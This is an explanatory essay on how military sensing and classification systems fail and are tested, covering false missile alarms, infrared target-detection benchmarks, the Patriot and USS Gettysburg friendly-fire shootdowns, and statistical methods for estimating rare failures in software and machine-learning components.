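In November 1979, someone at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer. The tape simulated all the signals of a massive Soviet attack, so agreement between the displays would not have confirmed that an attack was real. Officials found the mistake by checking the raw satellite data, which had not passed through that computer and showed no launches. In a similar Soviet accident in January 1978, a radar commander ran a simulated Chinese attack during a visit by a party official, and the alarm reached the General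 Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

An alarm can also be false when the sensor has worked properly. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. On radar the rocket resembled an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Forden and colleagues believe that satellite data reassured Russian leaders because the data showed no launches from American missile fields. But the satellites did not cover the oceans where the submarines patrol, so their data could not rule out a launch from a submarine.

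Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack makes the system more likely to miss a real one and delays the warning. If two sensors each detect 95% of attacks independently, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. In 1983, satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning and radars at most 15, so waiting for the radars would have used up half of that time.

### Learned detectors and one false pixel in a million

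Researchers train neural networks to find distant aircraft, drones and missiles that fill only a few pixels of an infrared image. In *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) count 23 publications on the subject from 2017 and 320 from 2026. They list early warning and missile tracking among the uses, but note that no single large, realistic dataset covers the range of real-world conditions.

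The main benchmarks are small. IRSTD-1K has 1,001 images and NUAA-SIRST has 427, according to *DCCS-Det* (2026). *Na-IRSTD* (2026) reports that a third, NUDT-SIRST, has 1,327 images, all synthetic.

*Seeing through Denoising* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 detectors, using published figures for the competing detectors. The paper's own detector, DiffIRSTD, adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the scene without its targets. A second network then compares the reconstruction with the original. Each entry in the table gives the detection probability, followed by the number of pixels per million wrongly marked as target.

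| Detector | IRSTD-1K | NUDT-SIRST | NUAA-SIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Hat, a classical filter | 75.1%; 1,432 | 78.4%; 167 | 79.8%; 1,012 |
| U-Net, a standard network | 93.9%; 26.6 | 99.0%; 3.4 | 94.3%; 15.4 |
| DiffIRSTD | 91.9%; 13.6 | 99.5%; 1.7 | 97.0%; 7.6 |
| IRMamba, a newer network design | 95.8%; 5.9 | 99.3%; 1.3 | 99.4%; 0.9 |

The networks are far better than the classical filter, but choosing between them is harder. Qian and colleagues report the best results on all three sets for how well the marked pixels match a target's outline. But a missile-warning crew cares more about detections and false alarms, and IRMamba is usually ahead on those. On IRSTD-1K, DiffIRSTD halves the false pixels of the plain U-Net but also misses more targets. The reported percentages fit a test set of 297 targets, so the difference in detections is only six targets. Raising the U-Net's threshold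 might have produced a similar trade-off, and only a full ROC curve would show whether DiffIRSTD is better on this set.

Qian and colleagues also describe only a training set and a test set, with no third set for choosing the detector's settings. On IRSTD-1K, the detector had 13.6 false pixels per million with one setting at 0.1, the value they chose, compared with 18.4 at 0.05 and 23.2 at 0.3. If they chose 0.1 based on these test results, the rate on new images would probably be higher than 13.6.

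A video sensor with 640 by 512 pixels, running at 30 frames a second, produces 9.8 million pixel values a second. Even with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per pixel, it would mark about ten false pixels every second, or some 35,000 an hour, before tracking filtered them. At DiffIRSTD's false-alarm rate on IRSTD-1K, it would mark 134 a second. For one false pixel in 100 hours of flight, the probability would have to be about 3 × 10^−13, more than three million times lower than one in a million.

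Tracking would remove nearly all random specks, but glints and the edges of sunlit clouds can last for many frames. These benchmarks use single images, so they can't measure how many false pixels would survive tracking. False pixels also come in clumps. If the NUAA-SIRST test images measure 256 by 256 pixels, IRMamba's rate amounts to about 12 false pixels in the entire test, which could all belong to one or two objects.

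Researchers usually train and test a detector on the same dataset, a practice that gave misleading scores with radar images. The survey's companion volume on deep learning, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), Part 2, criticizes this practice. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) recommends also testing each model on datasets other than its own. *Na-IRSTD* partly follows this recommendation by providing a set of difficult images, IRSTD-Hard, that researchers use only for testing. *Rethinking Evaluation* also describes errors in which a detector splits one target into several or merges several into one. Such errors could be serious in missile warning. Petrov, for example, based his judgement partly on how many missiles the system reported.

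### An infrared sensor on a fighter

The US Navy's F/A-18 fighters can carry an infrared search and track sensor, which finds distant aircraft by their heat when an enemy is jamming the radar. This sensor has to solve much the same problem as the benchmark detectors. The Navy flew the sensor's operational test between April and September 2024, and DOT&E found that it could detect realistic targets at useful ranges but that other problems limited its value in air combat. The details are classified, and the public account gives no false-alarm rate.

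DOT&E judged the sensor not operationally suitable because it failed every four hours on average and crews had to restart it repeatedly. Two software updates raised the average time between failures to 12 hours, but the requirement was 40. If failures occur at a constant rate, a sensor with a 12-hour average has an 85% chance of completing a two-hour flight without failing, compared with 95% for one with the required 40-hour average.

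These failures happened often enough that a few months of flying exposed them. DOT&E notes that many were found only then because the Navy had done minimal developmental testing with representative hardware. The Navy approved full-rate production in June 2025, and DOT&E ended its oversight the next month.

### Testing missile defence in simulation

A missile-defence system has to detect a launch, track the missile and guide an interceptor to it. Testers can't launch a realistic attack of dozens of missiles whenever they want to try new software. Even in flight tests with real targets, the Missile Defense Agency sometimes simulates the interceptor instead of launching one. It did so in March 2025 against a manoeuvring hypersonic target and in June against a target representing an intercontinental missile.

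Much of the evidence therefore has to come from computer models. Before testers rely on a model, they verify that it works as its designers intended and validate it against real-world measurements. An independent body should then accredit it, or accept it for a particular use. DOT&E reports that the accreditation rate has risen but that significant gaps remain. For example, the agency has not validated its models of the debris left by an interception, which could confuse sensors looking for the next missile. Enemies are also developing missiles faster than the agency can model them.

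The agency had been developing a digital simulation of the whole defence system. It removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E concludes that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

More simulation would not replace flight tests, because the models must be checked against real results. A model that correctly predicts the outcomes of ten flight tests could still be wrong in up to 26% of similar engagements, at 95% confidence, and the ten tests would provide little evidence about larger attacks. DOT&E adds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to recreate realistic combat. DOT&E recommends flying relevant interception tests before running the simulations that count as operational tests, so that engineers can check the debris models first.

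Combat provides some of the missing data. The agency has analysed how its systems performed in real events, and DOT&E calls this work highly valuable for assessing the systems, improving their software and finding features to add to future tests. But DOT&E lacks access to the Army's data on the performance of Patriot, an air-defence system that Ukraine has used against Russian attacks. Patriot is also one of the systems that still have no accredited model in the test simulations.

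## Air defence: friendly aircraft classified as threats

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot used no machine learning, and engineers had written its classification rules by hand. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser using a different air-defence system shot down one of the Navy's own jets for several of the same reasons.

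### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. In 2003 its computer compared the speed, height and path of each radar track with stored criteria for different kinds of target. A fast object descending towards the battery could match the criteria for an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's signals.

The system also used *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1.

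The lack of a transponder reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, although a correct reply is strong evidence that it is friendly. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If 1% of those flights had a broken transponder, about 410 friendly flights would not have replied, or about 46 for each missile engagement.

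Patriot batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles and could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the system classified it as a missile.

The task force described the operating protocol as largely automatic. The software detected, tracked and classified objects, and the crew could accept or question its classification. They could hold fire, check for an IFF reply or ask headquarters, if they had time and a working connection. The Army had trained them to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people cannot examine each track.

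### Three incidents in eleven days

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply, got none and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings are summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributing factors. One was the classification criteria, which engineers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. This made the criteria so broad that an aircraft on a normal landing approach could match them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

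The Tornado's transponder had also failed without the crew knowing. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

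The battery could have checked Mode 1 as well, but it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as another factor. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training had taught them to fire early and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

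On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Dewitte (2003) reported the next day, in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the task force, the battery had looked like an enemy missile site, so in this case the misidentification that led to a shot was on the aircraft's side.

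It is less clear what the Patriot crew could have done. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. Neither the task force's summary nor the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* supports this. An F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis". If such lock-ons were common, there were many warnings before anyone died, although a lock-on does not prove the battery had classified the aircraft as a missile.

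Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written about the need to steer clear of Patriot batteries, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he was flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala misidentified the jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile and reported it to its command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery misidentified the jet as a missile heading towards the battery. The command centre ordered two launches, and White died.

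The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports these details from Central Command's summary. With each report, the three teams became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the batteries used the same type of system to look at the same aircraft, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The summary does not explain why the teams classified a jet as a much faster missile or what happened to the jet's IFF. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

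### Millions of chances to make a mistake

The task force called Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success and attributed the shootdowns partly to how often Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft. It reasoned that with 41,000 flights and about 60 batteries, there could have been millions of these observations, so even a very small chance of error in each could have led to a shootdown.

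If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. No battery saw every flight, but a battery could also misclassify the same aircraft at several points along its path, so two million is a reasonable figure for an example. Suppose the chance of a fatal error is one in a million per observation:

expected errors = 2,000,000 × 10^−6 = 2

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^2,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−2 ≈ 86%

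The example matches the two actual shootdowns because its error rate, one in a million, was chosen for convenience. Two events are too few to measure the rate well. Even if the figure of two million observations is right, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 errors per million observations.

The 86% also depends on errors being independent, but an aircraft with a dead transponder is at risk from every battery it passes, and one badly written rule affects all the batteries at once. If errors came in groups of ten, the expected number would still be two, but the chance of at least one would be only 18%. Most wars would then have no shootdowns, and a few would have many.

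The large number of observations explains why a small error rate was not good enough, but it did not make the deaths unavoidable. The error rate would have to be about one in 39 million to reduce the chance of any error in two million observations to 5%. An extra check that caught 39 out of 40 errors would achieve that. The task force also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which reduce the number of observations rather than the error rate. If corridors prevented three-quarters of the observations, the chance of at least one error would fall from 86% to 39%.

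The task force also put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. This imbalance creates the same base-rate problem as in searches for rare vehicles in aerial images. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of these engagements were mistakes, even though the error rate per observation was tiny.

### Why testing had not prevented it

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one per 20,500. A test with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 2% chance of producing a shootdown, even if it had reproduced wartime conditions perfectly.

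Before the war, testers had only one flight simulator for the initial operational test, so they could examine only one battery at a time. They could not have seen two batteries reinforce each other's mistake, as happened with White's jet. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit told CBS that operators saw false missile tracks, some caused by friendly aircraft and some where there was nothing at all. Signals from neighbouring radars could have caused some of these tracks, and testing one battery at a time would not have shown that either.

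Engineers originally designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving it against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The task force found that Patriot's protocols, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. A test built around missile attacks mostly measures how many missiles the crew stops, so a crew that fires too readily can still score well.

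Mode 4, which identifies friendly aircraft, performed very poorly in Iraq, and the task force noted that it had done so in many training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it. Testers had therefore already seen this component fail often, but its failure rarely coincided with an aircraft on the wrong path and a crew ready to fire.

The task force's other main finding was that Patriot, surveillance aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and software to share their tracks, although planners assumed they were sharing them. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The task force recommended better links, a repaired IFF system and more control for operators. By December 2004 the Army had added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the classification software. Confirming from combat that such changes worked would take a long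 time, because even at the old error rate, another war of the same size would have had a 14% chance of passing without a shootdown.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Nobody died or suffered a major injury, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

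Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Sailors on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Their system showed the two jets as "unknown", and the sailors mistook them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

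IFF should have corrected them, as should Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share positions. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators quoted by Air Force Times (2025) said the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both were working.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes further problems. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the launches. The surveillance aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strike.

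Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved either jet, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. But the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18, and only the crew's decision not to fire protected it.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 |
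|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Known identification failure | Aircraft's transponder silent, Mode 1 codes not loaded | Not explained in the official summary | Ship's IFF and Link 16 faulty |
| Who decided to fire | Battery crew | Command centre | Ship's captain |
| Official view of the decision | Within the rules | No disciplinary action | Neither reasonable nor prudent |
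| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Tornado and Gettysburg cases are the most alike. In both, IFF had failed without the people relying on it knowing, poor communications kept the crew from understanding the wider situation, and the crew was expecting missiles. Twenty years after the task force complained about data links, a Navy crew still could not reliably tell where its own aircraft were.

Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the Gettysburg's display showed "unknown" and the crew judged the aircraft hostile. Designers want a system that lacks information to show "unknown", but this does not protect friendly aircraft if operators treat it as hostile. Officials also told The War Zone that a software fault affecting IFF was present across the fleet, not only on the Gettysburg. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis, the ships' weapon system.

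The Gettysburg also shows why errors are not independent. The same faulty picture put three friendly jets at risk within minutes.

### Later and luckier cases

Counts of shootdowns leave out mistakes that did no damage. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone that its crew could not identify. Both missed because of a technical error, according to The Maritime Executive.

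During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The term "air defences" may include a fighter, since sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three, but Janes described that claim as uncorroborated. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If one pilot did fire at all three, this would be another cluster of errors with a shared cause.

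According to Central Command's preliminary finding, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft; the full investigation continues (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Central Command has not said whether a weapon hit the jet. The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" (Associated Press, 2026, *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'*), so anyone counting such incidents will have to search for both terms. Investigators have not published the causes of either 2026 case, so we cannot yet learn much about sensor software from them.

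### Did the operators fail?

The Navy's investigators put much of the blame on people. They judged the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Task & Purpose reports that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge one another firmly enough. The investigators also thought people had relied on technology instead of judgement, according to The Maritime Executive.

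This is partly right. Link 16 had failed that evening, and the sailors who had watched IFF fail for weeks had good reason to doubt a missing reply. But information held somewhere in a group of ships does not always reach the captain, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down at that moment. The investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The faulty equipment and the weeks apart from the carrier explain much of this. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk.

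The case against blaming operators is stronger for Patriot. The Tornado's crew died because soldiers followed their training, their rules and the classification on their screen. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, though they influenced one another. The task force recommended more operator control, but that helps only if operators have other information to check the software's classification against, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had little. Taking longer to check is also risky, because a crew that waits to see whether an apparent anti-radiation missile changes course may lose its radar if the missile is real.

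More than 30 American warships took part in the same fighting, many with the same software fault, and only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a Navy jet. That does not by itself show that its crew was more prone to error, because if all the ships had been equally likely to make such a rare mistake, the first mistake would still have happened on a single ship.

The Navy could get better evidence by using a simulator to show the same displays, with the same hidden faults, to 20 other crews who do not know the case. If ten fired, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all crews who would fire would be 27% to 73%, and replacing one captain would do little good. If none fired, the share would be below 14%, at the same confidence level, and the Navy would have a much better case for blaming this crew.

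## Underwater vehicles and collision avoidance: estimating failures not yet seen

Investigators could estimate a rough error rate for Patriot from its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but engineers often have to judge a system that has not failed yet. They can combine its test record with earlier evidence, add up separate estimates for different conditions, or use a program to search for failures in simulation.

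### The limit on testing

Regulators usually require the most critical equipment on airliners to have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. At that rate, a single unit would run for 114,000 years on average before its first failure. By the rule of three, showing the rate with 95% confidence would require running the unit for 342,000 years without a failure.

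Two NASA engineers reached the same conclusion that year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also worked out how the time depends on the number of inputs:

expected test time = *R* · *K* · *t* / *P*

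Here *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs per hour in real use, *t* is the length of the mission in hours and *P* is the allowed probability of failure. With a tenth of a second per test, the results are:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
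| 1 per month | 16 days |

A program that makes one decision a month can still be hard to test, although it looks testable and a radar tracker does not. Slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second to process each input, and someone also has to establish the right answer. For a mine classifier, that means knowing what is on the seabed.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th, the estimated mean time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. Each repair may also add a new fault.

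Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about 10^−8 times per hour at one run per second.

However, testers can't establish that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programming team. If joint failures occur on average once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years still has a 92% chance of showing none. Testers face the same difficulty with two sensors that confirm each other's missile warnings, and with a recogniser paired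 with a run-time monitor.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find their original argument still valid. They note that cheaper computing allows far more simulated tests, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. They also explain that the limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can gather, and that they did not set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as is commonly believed.

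Many military requirements are low enough to check by testing. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simple, conservative designs may offer less protection against an enemy. For a limit of 10^−4 failures per hour, a combined 30,000 hours without a failure is enough, which ten units running continuously can complete in about four months.

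### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and *Bayesian inference* combines that knowledge with the test results. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises the probability of the rates that best fit the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior that expresses almost complete ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another *t* hours without one is then

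*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour mission, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. For an even chance of lasting 10^9 hours, testers would first have to watch it run for 10^9 hours without a failure.

A more favourable prior gives a more favourable result from the same tests, so it is easy to assume too much. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure probability is below one in 1,000, but no grounds for choosing a full probability distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the statement that the engineer can defend. It uses whichever prior gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement.

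Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, derive that result. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a design goal *ε*. The testers want to show that it is below a less demanding limit *p*. In the worst case, the true value is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*, because these are the two values on either side that clean tests distinguish least well. After *n* tests without a failure,

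confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose a navy wants to show that a sonar classifier misses fewer than 1% of mines, and the classifier's developers aimed for a miss rate of 0.1%. The table shows how many mines the classifier must find in a row.

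| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Mines found without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| No prior used (rule of three) | 300 |

The conservative method requires fewer tests than the rule of three only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. Below that, it requires more.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. Under classical statistics, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A company that is already 90% sure the car is 100 times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, and one that is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

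Testing on fewer mines is dangerous if the prior confidence is undeserved. A classifier that misses 1.5% of mines has a 29% chance of finding 83 in a row, but only a 1% chance of finding 300. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the prior confidence could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify it by established methods. There is no obvious equivalent of this safety system for a mine classifier.

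A developer's track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer would therefore need eight successes out of eight to justify 90% confidence in the next project. Success here means that a system met its reliability goal, which may take years of use to establish when the goal concerns rare failures.

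The advantage of a strong prior can also disappear after one failure. With one death on record, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a somewhat stricter safety claim, even with 90% prior confidence, while a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every death rate as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

Tests in one place are weaker evidence about how a system will perform in another. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to use it in a second. The company needs another 19 million clean miles there if it is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, and about 170 million if it is only 80% sure. The same reasoning applies to Knifefish, which the Navy had tested only in waters like those where its developers trained it. The Navy could have counted those missions towards a claim about another harbour,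 but how much they counted would have depended on how sure it was that the new seabed was no more difficult for Knifefish.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method from limits on the failure rate to the chance that a system handles its next *m* inputs without failing. For the sonar classifier with 90% prior confidence and 83 mines found in a row, their formula gives at least an 88% chance of finding the next 100 mines without a miss. The worst case assigns the remaining 10% of the prior a miss rate of about 0.9%, which is low enough to produce no misses in the tests but high enough to cause one later. A much higher miss rate would probably have shown up already.

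The result in this example comes mostly from the prior. The same worst-case chance was already 81% before any tests, so 83 successes added only seven percentage points. Without the favourable prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 45%. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another, and that small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect, which is a concern for images recorded on the same dive.

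Defence testers have begun to use Bayesian methods to pool different kinds of evidence. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving* (2023) describes work for DOT&E that combines results from contractor, developmental and operational tests with results from simulations. This could considerably reduce the testing needed, as long as analysts don't treat a simulated success as equal to one at sea.

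### Adding up the cells

An overall test score gives no indication of where a learned recogniser fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide all possible inputs into small regions, which they call cells, and estimate the failure probability in each. They then weight each estimate by the operational profile:

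*λ* = *w*₁*λ*₁ + *w*₂*λ*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*λ*ₘ

Here *λ*ᵢ is the chance of a wrong answer in cell *i*, *w*ᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in that cell, and *λ* is the chance of a wrong answer on the next input. For an illustration with only three cells, suppose an underwater vehicle uses a camera to recognise objects:

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
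|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 |
| Murky water | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| Half-buried object | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000200 |
| All | 1 | – | 0.000389 |

The vehicle makes about four errors in 10,000 images, and about two of them involve half-buried objects, which appear in one image in 1,000. A random test of 10,000 images would include only about ten of these objects. If testers instead stage 1,000 images of half-buried objects, they can measure the vehicle's 20% failure rate on them to within about 2.5 percentage points.

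Testers also need to know what share of inputs show a half-buried object, which is often harder to measure. If the estimate of 0.001 came from one such object in 1,000 recorded images, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 0.00003 to 0.0056. The total failure probability could then be from 0.0002 to 0.0013, and using more staged images would not narrow that range.

Dong and colleagues work with far smaller cells, in four steps:

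1. Measure how different two inputs must be before they can show different kinds of object, and make the cells smaller than that. Everything in a cell should then have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the share of real inputs in each cell from recorded data, by spreading each recorded example smoothly over its surroundings.
3. Generate many slightly altered inputs in each cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.
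4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share and add up the results.

The first step saves a lot of work because nobody has to label the altered inputs by hand. But many cells contain no recorded example, and for those the method treats the model's most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions. Many rare failures would occur in those regions.

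The first test of the method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the method estimated a failure probability of only 0.49%, with an upper limit barely above that. If the test points were a fair sample of real use, 1.8% also estimates the failure probability, so the difference needs an explanation. The way empty cells were labelled may explain part of it. The upper limit accounts only for random error in the calculation, not for doubt about its assumptions.

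Images require further shortcuts. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so splitting each number's range in two would create 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test only a sample of cells, each centred on an existing image, so the estimate omits conditions that nobody has photographed.

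Errors within a cell can be very rare, so the method estimates their probability with *multilevel splitting*. The program generates altered images, keeps the 10% that come closest to causing an error, makes new variations of those, and repeats. If it reaches errors after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 images per round, this takes about 6,000 images and gives an estimate with a relative error of around 23% at best. Simple random sampling would need about 18 million images for the same precision. Unlike importance sampling, multilevel splitting doesn't require engineers to choose a replacement distribution beforehand.

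On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the results differed sharply from ordinary test scores:

| Training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

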